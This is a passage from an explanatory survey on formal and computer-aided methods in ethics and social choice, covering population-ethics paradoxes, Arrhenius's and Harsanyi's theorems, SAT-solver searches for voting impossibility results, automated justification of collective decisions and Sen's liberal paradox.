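The last row has an easy model in which each population exists in one world. The A-world is better than the B-world, the B-world is better than the A+-world, and the A+-world and the A-world are equally good. The tie rules out a cycle in which each world is better than the next. All three judgements hold on every reading.

The model isn't quasi-transitive, since a quasi-transitive ranking would have to put the A-world above the A+-world. If each population existed in only one world, a quasi-transitive ranking would leave the paradox in place on every reading, so avoiding it requires a population that exists in several worlds. Suppose A exists in two worlds, and A+ and B in one each. The B-world is better than the A+-world, the B-world and the second A-world are incomparable, and every other pair is equally good. On the optimality reading,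 A is now better than B, because the first A-world is at least as good as all the others, while the B-world is not at least as good as the second A-world. P1 and P2 also hold. But A is better than B only because one A-world is incomparable with the B-world, and it's doubtful that anyone believes P0 for that reason.

On the maximality reading, the judgements are compatible only if there is an endless series of better and better B-worlds. By P1, some A+-world is best among the worlds with A or A+. By P2, no A+-world is best among the worlds with A+ or B, so some B-world is better than this one. By P0, no B-world is best among the worlds with A or B, so another world with A or B is better still. It can't be an A-world, because quasi-transitivity would then make it better than the original A+-world, and no A-world is. So it is another B-world, and the last step repeats forever. The judgements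 therefore contradict each other if the number of worlds is finite. Sledgehammer confirmed this for up to seven worlds but ran out of time beyond that, so Parent and Benzmüller proved the general result by hand.

They conclude that one can weaken transitivity instead of discarding it, and that transitivity may not be the only cause of the paradox. Their closing summary recommends quasi-transitivity on every reading, which is too strong given their own result about finite models. They consider it questionable to escape the paradox through endless series, because under maximality a set without a best world makes everything obligatory. They leave it to philosophers to decide whether their encoding makes the Repugnant Conclusion more or less persuasive.

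Even under the weaker requirements, every model of the three judgements has A better than B and B better than A+, but A not better than A+. "Better than" is therefore not transitive for populations, whether or not it is transitive for worlds. Someone who thinks the meaning of "better than" makes it transitive has as much reason to reject these models as to reject Temkin's proposal.

### Arrhenius's theorems and the steps between good and bad lives

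Another response is to reject P1. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has therefore looked for less disputable premises that still lead to a contradiction. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) presents the simplest of his theorems, which has four conditions:

- **Quality.** Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
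- **Dominance Addition.** Adding lives worth living while making everyone else better off doesn't make a population worse.
- **Inequality Aversion.** For any group at a high level, there is a large enough group at a low level such that putting everyone at a given level in between would be at least as good.
- **Egalitarian Dominance.** A perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

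Suppose a thousand people at level 100 are a population of the kind Quality describes, and levels 1 to 3 are very low. Raise the thousand to level 101 and add a million people at level 1. If a million is enough for Inequality Aversion, then 1,001,000 people at level 2 are at least as good as this mixed population. Egalitarian Dominance implies that the same number at level 3 are better still, and Quality implies that the original thousand are at least as good as the population at level 3. So the original thousand are better than the mixed population, which contradicts Dominance Addition.

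Inequality Aversion is a strong condition, and Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, does without it. He keeps Egalitarian Dominance and adds four conditions:

- **Non-Elitism.** Lowering one person's welfare slightly is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** Lowering one person's welfare slightly is acceptable if it raises enough other people from very low to very high positive welfare.
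- **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding the bad ones.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. Total utilitarianism violates Weak Quality Addition because its sum lets enough lives barely worth living outweigh any amount of suffering.

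The proof applies Non-Elitism repeatedly to move people from excellent lives down to poor ones. This works only if finitely many slight steps connect any two levels of welfare, an assumption called Finite Fine-Grainedness. Arrhenius assumed that only finitely many levels lie between any two, and treated neighbouring levels as slightly different. He thought this assumption harmless because, if there were always another level between any two, one could work with a finely spaced selection of levels.

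In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, Thornley builds on work by Teruji Thomas and Erik Carlson to explain why it isn't harmless. In a story by the philosopher Roger Crisp, a soul can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. The oyster's life has only mild pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes it slightly better, yet many people think no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

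The view called Lexical Totalism turns this into a ranking. Each life has an amount *h* of higher goods, such as autonomy or love, and an amount *l* of lower goods, such as mild pleasure. For a population X, let *H*(X) and *L*(X) be the sums of these amounts. Then

X is at least as good as Y if and only if *H*(X) > *H*(Y), or *H*(X) = *H*(Y) and *L*(X) ≥ *L*(Y).

If slight differences in welfare involve only lower goods, no series of slight steps leads from Haydn's life to the oyster's. Lexical Totalism then satisfies all five of Arrhenius's conditions, so it is a countermodel to the theorem once Finite Fine-Grainedness is dropped. Any finite series of welfare levels from Haydn's life to the oyster's will still include a neighbouring pair that differs in higher goods, and the drop between those two levels isn't slight.

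One could try to defend Finite Fine-Grainedness by arguing that autonomy and love come in degrees. Thornley finds this argument forceful but not decisive and replaces the assumption. Instead of a certain loss for one person, the new conditions involve a small increase in the risk of a loss. Let *b* and *b* − 1 be neighbouring levels, however far apart, and let *c* be lower than both. Risky Non-Elitism requires that for some number *n* and some probability *p* = 1/*k*, it is acceptable to increase one person's risk of dropping from *b* to *b* − 1 by *p* if this raises *n* people from *c* to *b* − 1. After *k* applications the risk has grown to *kp* = 1, and *kn* people have benefited. By transitivity,

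X + [*b*] + *kn*[*c*] ≼ X + [*b* − 1] + *kn*[*b* − 1].

Here X is any group of unaffected people at levels from *c* to *b*, [*b*] is one life at level *b*, and ≼ means "is at most as good as". This is the original Non-Elitism, except that it now holds even when the drop is large. General Non-Extreme Priority follows from a risky version in the same way, and the rest of Arrhenius's proof still works.

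The probability *p* can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Thornley calculates that if a coin with this chance of heads had been flipped a million times per millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be below 10⁻⁷³. A Lexical Totalist who ranks prospects by expected goods has to say that no amount of pleasure for others can make up for such a risk to one person's autonomy. This is much harder to believe than the same claim about a certain loss. To get this result, Thornley has to assume a transitive ranking of risky prospects as well as of populations.

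Thornley also reports a correction by Thomas. In the 2011 paper, Weak Quality Addition lets the number of terrible lives depend on which other people exist, but the proof requires a slightly stronger condition, that a single number works whoever else exists.

### Harsanyi's theorem with and without expected utility

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that anyone who accepts some modest principles about risk has to evaluate societies by adding up utilities. His theorem concerns a fixed group of *n* people and lotteries over outcomes. If a lottery *L* gives outcome *x* the probability *L*(*x*), its expected utility for someone with utility function *u* is

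E_L[*u*] = Σ *L*(*x*)*u*(*x*).

Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the ranking for society also has this form, with some utility function *U*. He added the strong Pareto principle, now applied to lotteries: society prefers one if somebody does and nobody prefers the other, and is indifferent if everyone is. It follows that, up to a constant,

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*), with positive weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ.

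*Measure of Morality* (2025) gives a formal version, which also assumes that every combination of individual utilities occurs in some outcome.

An example with two people shows where the sum comes from. Ann and Bob can each receive a benefit worth 1. One coin toss decides which of them gets it, and another decides whether both get it or neither does. Each person has an expected utility of ½ under either toss, so by Pareto society is indifferent between the two. Since society also maximises expected utility,

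½*U*(Ann only) + ½*U*(Bob only) = ½*U*(both) + ½*U*(neither).

If we set *U*(neither) = 0, then *U*(both) = *U*(Ann only) + *U*(Bob only). An egalitarian might object here, because the first toss always leaves Ann and Bob unequal and the second never does. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists some contributions to the long debate about whether the theorem supports utilitarianism and whether it neglects fair distribution.

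McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, asked what remains if one drops expected utility. They start from a single ranking of prospects for an individual, which also covers comparisons between different people, and they make three assumptions about the ranking for society:

- **Anteriority.** Two lotteries are equally good if each person faces the same prospect in both.
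- **Reduction to Prospects.** If everyone is certain to end up equally well off, society ranks lotteries as an individual would rank the prospect that everybody shares.
- **Two-Stage Anonymity.** Swapping people's positions makes no difference, even if the swap happens in only one branch of a lottery.

These assumptions are enough for the individual ranking to determine the social one. If *P*ᵢ(*L*) is the prospect that person *i* faces under *L*, then

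*L* is at least as good as *L*′ if and only if *p*_L is at least as good as *p*_L′, where *p*_L = (1/*n*)(*P*₁(*L*) + … + *P*ₙ(*L*)).

So *p*_L is the prospect of someone with an equal chance of being each member of the society. The proof of the formula replaces *L* with a lottery that first shuffles everyone's positions at random. Two-Stage Anonymity implies that this new lottery is as good as *L*, and everyone in it faces *p*_L. Anteriority implies that it is as good as a lottery in which everyone faces *p*_L and is certain to share the same fate. Reduction to Prospects covers lotteries of that kind.

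Suppose one society has two people at welfare levels 5 and 1, and another has two people at level 3. Which is better depends on whether an individual should prefer an even chance of 5 or 1 to a certain 3. If individuals judge by expected welfare, the societies are equally good. A cautious individual might instead square the probability of doing better than the worst case. The gamble is then worth 1 + (½)² × 4 = 2, so the equal society is better. With extreme caution, only the worst-off person's welfare counts.

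If the individual ranking does follow expected utility, the social ranking is given by

*V*(*L*) = E_L[*u*(*W*₁) + … + *u*(*W*ₙ)],

where *W*ᵢ is person *i*'s welfare. This is Harsanyi's sum with equal weights, and it no longer requires a separate assumption that society maximises expected utility.

The theorem extends to populations of different sizes if we add one further condition and treat nonexistence, Ω, as a possible fate. The sum then contains *u*(*W*ᵢ) − *u*(Ω) for each person. McCarthy and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the Repugnant Conclusion reduces to the claim that, for one person, a life barely worth living is better than some small chance of an excellent life with nonexistence otherwise. For example, to compare ten billion excellent lives with ten trillion barely worth living, we would consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of an excellent life.

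### Sufficient premises, minimal premises and reversals

Premises are sufficient for a conclusion if they entail it. They form a minimal premise set if removing any one of them would leave the rest insufficient. A reversal would also require the conclusion to entail a premise, given the base theory.

P1, P2 and transitivity are a minimal premise set for the denial of P0. Without transitivity, the model with a tie between the A-world and the A+-world makes P0 true, and it's easy to find transitive rankings that satisfy P0 and either P1 or P2. Yet full transitivity is stronger than necessary, since the transitivity of "better than" alone is enough. Checking that a set is minimal therefore shows whether one can delete a premise, but not whether one can weaken it.

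There is no reversal from the Repugnant Conclusion to P1. Consider a ranking that subtracts a tiny critical level from each person's welfare before adding up. The Repugnant Conclusion holds, because enough people slightly above the critical level outweigh any population of excellent lives. But P1 fails, because adding people below the critical level makes things worse even if their lives are just worth living. Generalising the paradox gives a reversal for transitivity. "Better than" is transitive if and only if there are no populations X, Y and Z such that X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is not worse than X. But this merely restates transitivity.

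Parent and Benzmüller establish which properties are sufficient for the contradiction, and their countermodels show that it doesn't follow when no such property is assumed. Elsewhere in the paper they come closer to looking for reversals, by comparing properties of betterness with principles about obligation. Sledgehammer proved that the properties imply the principles, but Nitpick found countermodels to the converse implications.

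Arrhenius's five conditions are a minimal inconsistent set if welfare is finely graded and one can measure it with numbers. For each condition, some ranking violates it and satisfies the other four:

| Condition given up | A ranking that satisfies the rest |
|---|---|
| Weak Quality Addition | Higher total welfare is better |
| Egalitarian Dominance | All populations are equally good |
| Weak Non-Sadism | Higher total welfare is better, after subtracting from each life a critical level somewhat above a life barely worth living |
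| General Non-Extreme Priority | Less total welfare below zero is better, and total welfare breaks ties |
| Non-Elitism | Only welfare below zero and welfare above a very high threshold count, and total welfare breaks ties |

Lexical Totalism shows that Finite Fine-Grainedness can't simply be deleted either. But Thornley's theorem shows that other premises can take its place, so not every impossibility result of this kind requires it.

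McCarthy and colleagues go further and prove reversals. Any social ranking that fits their formula satisfies Anteriority, Reduction to Prospects and Two-Stage Anonymity, so anyone who accepts the formula is committed to all three. They also use these assumptions as a base theory for comparing a strong form of Pareto with independence, the central axiom of expected utility theory. Independence requires that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect never change their ranking.

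Suppose that *m* out of *n* people face either prospect *P* or prospect *P*′, while the others face *Q* either way. Pareto requires society to rank the two lotteries as those *m* people would. By the formula, society compares a mixture of *P* and *Q* with a mixture of *P*′ and *Q*, with the same share of *Q* in each. Pareto therefore holds for all such cases if and only if independence holds for all mixtures with fractional shares. The base theory leaves both open, because the cautious individual who squares probabilities violates independence. The reversal is informative because people have debated Pareto as a principle about society and independence as a principle about rational choice, yet someone who accepts the base theory can't keep Pareto and reject independence. As McCarthy and colleagues remark, critics of independence may take this as evidence of a hidden problem with Pareto.

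### Is there a base theory for ethics?

The example is encouraging, but not everyone would accept its base theory. Suppose Ann and Bob have equally good claims to a single benefit. Two-Stage Anonymity implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann. Many people think the toss is better because it is fairer, an objection to Harsanyi that goes back to the economist Peter Diamond.

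A base theory that includes transitivity would rule out Temkin's solution to the mere addition paradox from the start, even though transitivity might seem a safer starting point. Temkin gives transitivity up, which Thornley calls a drastic step, and Thornley mentions that the philosopher John Broome regards transitivity as a logical truth.

The Pareto principle is widely accepted for a fixed group of people, but extending it to different populations causes trouble. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) discusses an example by Temkin in which a natural extension leads to a circle without any other moral assumption. One can construct such a circle with three possible people:

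| Population | Ann | Bob | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | doesn't exist |
| Y | doesn't exist | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | doesn't exist | 2 |

Suppose that one population is better than another if it is better for everyone who exists in both. Then Y is better than X because Bob is better off, Z is better than Y because Cleo is better off, and X is better than Z because Ann is better off.

Arrhenius chose his conditions to be as hard to reject as possible, but not everyone accepts them. The philosopher Knutsson thinks that a theory should not favour the trade-offs Arrhenius requires, so he calls the impossibility theorems "non-issues" for views like his. Egalitarian Dominance is perhaps the least controversial of the five conditions, but it compares only populations of the same size, and most of the interesting equivalences could not be proved from it alone.

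In reverse mathematics, a logician who doubts one of the stronger systems can work in a weaker one, and nearly everybody accepts the base system, RCA₀. Moral positions aren't ordered by strength in this way. Temkin rejects transitivity and Knutsson rejects certain trade-offs, and neither position is a weaker version of the other. Greaves (2017) writes in *Population axiology* that choosing a theory in this field seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

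Ethics can have local base theories, shared by the people in a particular debate. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, for instance, study a class of theories on which the value of additional people varies with the population. Given a mild further condition, any theory in this class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. Those who already work with such theories can treat the class as their base theory and learn what else they must accept if they avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. For anyone else, membership of the class is another premise that a conditional moral result must include.

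## Can a machine find which principles conflict and justify a decision from the accepted ones?

Arrow, Parfit and Arrhenius each had to guess which principles conflict before proving that they do. If someone writes the principles in a suitable form, a program can check every combination of them instead. The usual tool is a SAT (satisfiability) solver, which takes yes-or-no variables and a list of constraints, and either finds values that meet every constraint or establishes that there are none. Most of this work concerns voting, where principles are easy to write as constraints.

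### A voting problem as a list of constraints

Geist and Peters, in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, explain the method with a small case. Three voters rank three options without ties, and a rule picks one winner for every possible profile, meaning every possible set of ballots. They consider two principles:

- **Majority criterion.** If more than half of the voters rank an option first, it wins.
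- **Strategyproofness.** No voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

There are six possible rankings, so there are 6³ = 216 profiles and 3²¹⁶ possible rules, a number with 104 digits. Nobody can try them all. For the solver, each combination of a profile and an option gets a variable, which is true if that option wins at that profile. This makes 648 variables. The constraints are clauses, which are lists of statements at least one of which must be true. For the library, the park and the road, they look like this:

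| Requirement | Typical clause | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wins | The library wins here, or the park does, or the road does | 216 |
| There are no ties | The library doesn't win here, or the park doesn't | 648 |
| Majority criterion | The park wins here (where most voters rank it first) | 168 |
| Strategyproofness | The road doesn't win here, or the park doesn't win there (where a voter who prefers the park to the road could turn this profile into that one) | 11,664 |

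The total of 12,696 matches the count in Endriss's lecture slides, *Automated Reasoning 3* (2023). Geist and Peters give 12,048, which leaves out the clauses against ties. A solver shows in less than a second that no values satisfy all the clauses, so no rule satisfies both principles.

This answer doesn't explain why the principles conflict. For that, one can use a second program to delete clauses for as long as the rest remain contradictory. The result is a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a contradictory set of clauses that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. Endriss found one with only seven clauses. In words, they amount to a short proof about these ballots:

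| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | library | park | road |
| Bob | road | library | park |
| Cleo | park | road | library |

One of the three options has to win. If the park wins, Bob, who prefers the library to the park, can give the library a majority by pretending to like it best. If the library wins, Cleo can do the same for the road, and if the road wins, Ann can do it for the park. So whichever option wins, somebody gains by lying.

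### From the small case to the general theorem

A solver settles only the case it is given, but in 2009 Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin showed how to extend its result to larger cases by induction. For Arrow's theorem, they proved by hand that if a rule met Arrow's conditions with more voters or options, some rule would also meet them with fewer. A solver then showed that no rule meets them with two voters and three options, so none does in any larger finite case.

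The voting problem above shows how such a step works. Suppose some rule for four options satisfied both principles. We could turn it into a rule for three by adding a stadium at the bottom of every ballot and applying the four-option rule. The stadium can't win. If it did, Ann and then Bob could switch to ranking the library first. Neither switch could change the result, since any change would be a gain for the voter who switched, but after both switches the library has a majority and must win. So the new rule always picks one of the original three options, and it satisfies both principles because the four-option rule does. Since no rule for three options satisfies both, no rule for four does either, and the same argument extends to five or more options.

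The small case needs more than two voters. With only two, a dictatorship satisfies both principles, because an option has a majority only if both voters, including the dictator, rank it first. Geist and Peters also know of no similarly easy step from three voters to more, except by appealing to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Solvers can find the smallest number of voters at which principles conflict. In 1988 Hervé Moulin studied voting rules that always elect the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a majority vote between the two. He proved that with four options and 25 voters, under any such rule a voter can sometimes get a better result by not voting. Brandt, Geist and Peters later showed that the minimum is 12 voters. With 12 voters there are over 10¹⁶ profiles (combinations of the voters' rankings), too many to list. So they first proved a weaker theorem with an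 extra axiom, noticed that its proof used only 10 of the 24 possible rankings, and ran the solver on profiles made up of those ten.

### A search that found 84 impossibility theorems

Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, let the computer choose which axioms to combine. Their subject was how to rank sets of objects. Imagine bags of prizes from which someone else will draw one prize for you, with unknown odds. You know how you rank the prizes and want to rank the bags. Two axioms seem harmless:

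- **Dominance.** Adding a prize better than everything in a bag makes the bag better, and adding one worse than everything in it makes it worse.
- **Independence.** If one bag is better than another, adding the same new prize to both doesn't reverse the order.

Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that no complete and transitive ranking satisfies both axioms when there are at least six prizes. Here prize 1 is the best and prize 6 is the worst. The axioms first imply that a bag is exactly as good as a bag with only its best and worst prizes. For example, {2, 3} is better than {3}, so adding prize 1 to both shows that {1, 2, 3} is at least as good as {1, 3}. Likewise, {1} is better than {1, 2}, so adding prize 3 to both shows that {1, 3} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3}.

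If {3} were better than {2, 5}, then adding prize 6 to both would make {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. Filling in the middle prizes would then make {3, 4, 5, 6} at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, which contradicts dominance. So {2, 5} is at least as good as {3} and therefore better than {4}. Adding prize 1 to both {2, 5} and {4} makes {1, 2, 5} at least as good as {1, 4}. Filling in the middle prizes again makes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}, which also contradicts dominance.

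A solver confirmed the six-prize case in about five seconds. Geist and Endriss then took 20 axioms from the literature and tested their roughly one million combinations for up to eight objects. Solving every problem at one second each would have taken about 100 days. The search took about one day because they could infer many results without running the solver: a combination that contains a conflicting set also conflicts, and any part of a compatible set is compatible. They also replaced the separate inductions with a single theorem. For axioms of a certain logical form, which all 20 have, a conflict at one number of objects persists at every larger number.

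The search found 312,432 conflicting combinations. These reduce to 84 minimal theorems, in which every axiom is needed for the conflict. Some were already known, and many are variants of each other. One is obvious because it combines an axiom that favours uncertainty with one that disfavours it. But another contradicted a published result. In 2000 Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu had relied on four axioms being consistent: independence, a weak form of dominance, an aversion to uncertainty and a monotonicity condition. Arlegi pointed out the mistake in 2003 but didn't prove that the axioms conflict. The search showed that they do, with as few as four objects.

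This is good evidence that a machine can find conflicts that experts overlook, at least among principles that people have already listed. Geist and Peters add that in more complicated settings researchers usually have to form the conjectures themselves.

### Several minimal premise sets for one conclusion

The same tools can find the premises behind a conclusion. Give the solver the premises together with the denial of the conclusion. If they contradict each other, the conclusion follows. Now take a minimal unsatisfiable subset that contains the denial. The other members are a minimal premise set, because the solver can find a countermodel if any of them is removed. (The method also works for removing idle premises from arguments reconstructed from prose.)

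A minimal subset isn't always the smallest one. For the voting problem above, Endriss first got a subset of 21 clauses, then found the one with seven by shuffling the input. Each clause applies an axiom only to particular ballots, so testing whether the axiom is needed means removing all its clauses at once, as the search for the 84 theorems did. Sometimes even the smallest known subset is too large to read. Eberl and Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, needed about 200 profiles, so they checked the result in Isabelle.

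A conclusion can have several minimal premise sets that share no premise. Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, give examples using rules that allow ties. Suppose that three voters all rank the park first. Each of the following is enough to show that the park should be the only winner:

- **The Condorcet principle.** If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only winner.
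- **The Pareto principle.** An option doesn't win if everyone ranks some other option above it.
- **Faithfulness and reinforcement together.** Faithfulness requires that if only one person votes, that person's favourite wins. Reinforcement requires that if two separate groups would elect some of the same options, exactly those options win when the groups vote together.

Someone who rejects the Condorcet principle therefore still has two reasons to accept the park. In general, refuting a premise in one minimal set doesn't refute the conclusion, or even leave it unsupported. An AI system that gave only one derivation of a moral claim could make the claim look less well supported than it is.

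### Justifying an election result

Boixel and Endriss wanted to justify decisions to people who may not know or trust the voting rule. Their justifications have two parts. The normative basis is a set of general principles, and the explanation is a set of applications of these principles to particular ballots. The two have to meet four conditions:

1. The explanation forces the outcome, and no longer does so if any part of it is removed.
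2. Everything in the explanation is an application of a principle in the basis.
3. The basis contains only principles from a given list, which is meant to contain those the audience accepts.
4. At least one voting rule satisfies the whole basis.

The fourth condition ensures that the same basis can never justify two different outcomes of one election. Without it, one could justify any outcome by citing principles that contradict each other, such as the ones in Arrow's theorem.

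Different bases can, however. Boixel, Endriss and Nardi, in *Displaying Justifications for Collective Decisions*, describe five sommeliers who rank three wines:

| Sommelier | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chianti | Brunello | Amarone |
| 2 | Brunello | Chianti | Amarone |
| 3 | Chianti | Brunello | Amarone |
| 4 | Brunello | Amarone | Chianti |
| 5 | Amarone | Chianti | Brunello |

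Chianti beats each of the other wines by three votes to two, so the Condorcet principle makes it the only winner. But there is also a justification for a tie between Chianti and Brunello. It uses Pareto, reinforcement and neutrality, which requires a rule to treat all options alike. (The rule must also treat all voters alike, which the authors assume throughout.)

The first group is one of the two Chianti lovers and the sommelier who ranks Brunello first and Chianti second. Both prefer Chianti to Amarone, so by Pareto Amarone can't win in this group. The other two wines are in symmetrical positions, so by neutrality they tie. The rankings of the remaining three sommeliers form a cycle, with each wine first once, second once and third once, so by neutrality all three wines tie. Chianti and Brunello are winners in both groups, so by reinforcement they win when everyone votes together.

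Both derivations are valid, and together they prove that no rule satisfies all the principles they use. Someone who had agreed to every principle would therefore have to give one up, but the program can't determine which.

To find a justification, the program adds the constraint that the desired outcome does *not* occur and looks for a minimal unsatisfiable subset that includes this constraint. Boixel and Endriss ran this on representatives of all 216 profiles with three voters and three options, using seven axioms. 204 of the profiles have a Condorcet winner. In 168 of these, the six axioms other than the Condorcet principle are enough to justify electing only that winner. The remaining 36 also need the Condorcet principle, relative to this list of axioms. The other 12 profiles are circles like the one among the last three sommeliers, and there the axioms justify only a three-way tie.

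### Finding justifications quickly enough, and whether they convince anyone

Finding all the minimal justifications for one outcome took between 5 and 30 minutes, even with three voters and three options. The program also has to consider hypothetical elections in which only some of the voters take part, for a total of 342 profiles. With eight voters and four options, there are about 150 billion.

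Boixel and de Haan proved in *On the Complexity of Finding Justifications for Collective Decisions* that, if the axioms are stated in general form, every algorithm for finding out whether a justification exists takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in the worst case. The same is true of checking a justification that someone else has found. The method is supposed to make checking easy, and anyone can still follow a short derivation, like the one about wine, and see that the axioms entail the outcome. But checking a full justification also means confirming that nothing in it is superfluous and that some rule satisfies the whole basis.

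In practice a better search helps a lot. The algorithm that Nardi, Boixel and Endriss describe in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (2022) starts from the actual election and moves outward to profiles that some axiom connects to it, adding constraints as it goes instead of writing them all out in advance. They tested it on 180 elections with four candidates and five to eight voters, and consider it fast enough for decisions of practical interest.

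There is much less evidence about whether the results persuade people. The wine example comes from an online tool that shows a derivation one step at a time and lets users rate how clear and convincing it is. Endriss (2024) wrote in *Explainability in Social Choice*, two years after the tool's release, that researchers don't yet know what makes such an explanation good. In *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) tested automatically generated explanations in experiments, one of which had 465 participants. But those explanations cite desirable features of the voting rule instead of deriving the result step by step. They were also meant to make people more satisfied with the outcome, which an explanation can do without helping anyone judge its premises.

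### An atlas of Sen's liberal paradox

Amartya Sen's liberal paradox of 1970 brings individual rights into voting theory. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than expose a lewd neighbour to it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each has the right to decide between reading the book and nobody reading it, then nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, and the neighbour reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both would rather have the prude read it than the neighbour, so the social ranking goes in a circle.

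Hayashida's *Mapping the SAT/UNSAT Frontier of Sen's Liberal Paradox* (2026) considers every combination of five conditions for two people and four options. The conditions are unanimity, a right for each person to decide at least one pair of options, and three bans: on ranking two options above each other, on circles of three options and on circles of four. Of the 32 combinations, 30 are consistent. The conflict arises when all five conditions hold, and also when only the ban on circles of three is dropped. That ban isn't needed for the conflict because adding a fourth option that both people rank between the two in which someone reads the book turns Sen's circle into a circle of four. The other four conditions form a minimal conflicting set, meaning that giving up any one of them removes the conflict.

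Hayashida stresses that none of this is a new theorem. The atlas is useful because it also lists the ways out of the impossibility and comes with evidence that others can check without trusting the solver. For the setting with all five conditions, Lean replays the solver's proof that the 50,114 clauses are contradictory. For consistent settings, a separate program can check that a voting rule found by the solver satisfies the clauses. Lean also checks a proof of the impossibility stated directly in terms of the principles.

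However, nobody has proved that the clauses correctly express the principles, and Hayashida lists this as an assumption. Such a proof is possible, since *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) uses Lean to verify that a SAT encoding is correct. Even then, people have to judge whether the formal principles in Lean match the ones they care about.

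### Principles about how people decide

Voting axioms cover only some of what people want from a decision. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) defines axioms more broadly. It treats a decision as a situation, a rule and an outcome, and an axiom as any division of decisions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. This covers principles about outcomes alone, rules alone or both. In one example that combines both, a researcher wants the best conference paper chosen by plurality vote but doesn't care about the rule if their own paper wins.

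The wider definition reveals a problem with justifications. Suppose a committee elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda rule, which awards points for each place in a ranking. This year there is none, so the committee tells a member who favours the Borda rule that it used that rule. The member may be satisfied, but the committee's real rule would have ignored the Borda points if a Condorcet winner had existed. Abramowitz and Mattei call this counterfactual deception. They warn that this can easily happen when a program gives each person a justification based on that person's own principles.

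A series of decisions can also violate accepted principles by accident, even when each decision is validly justified by them. *Voting by Axioms* (Schmidtlein 2022) studies how to decide elections directly from a ranked list of axioms, without first choosing a voting rule. At each profile, the highest-ranked axiom that forces an outcome determines the result. Abramowitz and Mattei construct a case in which two axioms about rules each settle one profile, but the rule that results from combining these decisions violates both axioms.

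### Are moral principles too loose for a solver?

A critic could say that this works only because voting is unusually tidy, with a finite number of ballots and axioms that each give an exact verdict on every ballot. Singer's principle about preventing bad things applies to an unlimited number of situations, and its phrase "comparable moral importance" leaves many of them undecided.

The lack of finiteness is less of a problem when the aim is to find conflicts, because a principle that is supposed to hold everywhere must also hold in small cases. A contradiction with three voters is therefore enough to refute a combination of general principles. Related solvers can even handle rules that assign probabilities to options, although there are infinitely many such rules. But if a machine finds no conflict between moral principles in the cases it examines, they may still conflict in larger ones.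 For example, dominance and independence are compatible for five prizes but conflict for six.

Vagueness is the more serious problem. A partial answer is that a derivation needs only particular applications of its principles. The argument for the wine tie uses Pareto once, for two sommeliers who both rank Amarone last, and a reader could accept it there while doubting it elsewhere. Someone could also accept that a fashionable coat matters less than a life without having a general theory of comparable importance. But if too many specific verdicts replace the general principles, the premises end up close to the conclusion. The premise "You ought to give up this coat to save this life" is exact enough for any solver, but nobody who doubts the conclusion would accept it.

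Someone also has to translate the principle from ordinary language into an axiom, and Abramowitz and Mattei count how to do this among the open questions. Even voting theorists can find it tricky. Suppose two voters rank the park first, the library second and the road third, while a third voter ranks the library first, the road second and the park third. The Borda rule gives a tie between the park and the library. A theorem from 1974 derives the Borda rule from four axioms, and Boixel and Endriss's list had three of them in their usual form, yet their program couldn't justify the tie. The fourth axiom, reinforcement, says that two groups of voters with the same favourite should elect it when they vote together. The classic version applies to any two groups, including imaginary ones, while Boixel and Endriss's applies only to groups drawn from the actual voters. Someone who accepts the principle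 has probably never considered whether it covers imaginary voters.

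## What did formalising Gewirth's argument for human rights bring to light?

The arguments about voting and population start from moral principles that somebody can reject. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to avoid this by arguing that anyone who acts for a purpose must grant every agent a right to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. If Gewirth was right, there is a conditional moral result whose condition no agent can deny.

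The argument has also interested people who work on AI safety, because it would bind any machine that acts for purposes. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) mention an earlier call for someone to check the argument with a proof assistant. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller have since done so.

### The argument in plain words

Each step describes what an agent has to accept from their own point of view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains the steps roughly as follows:

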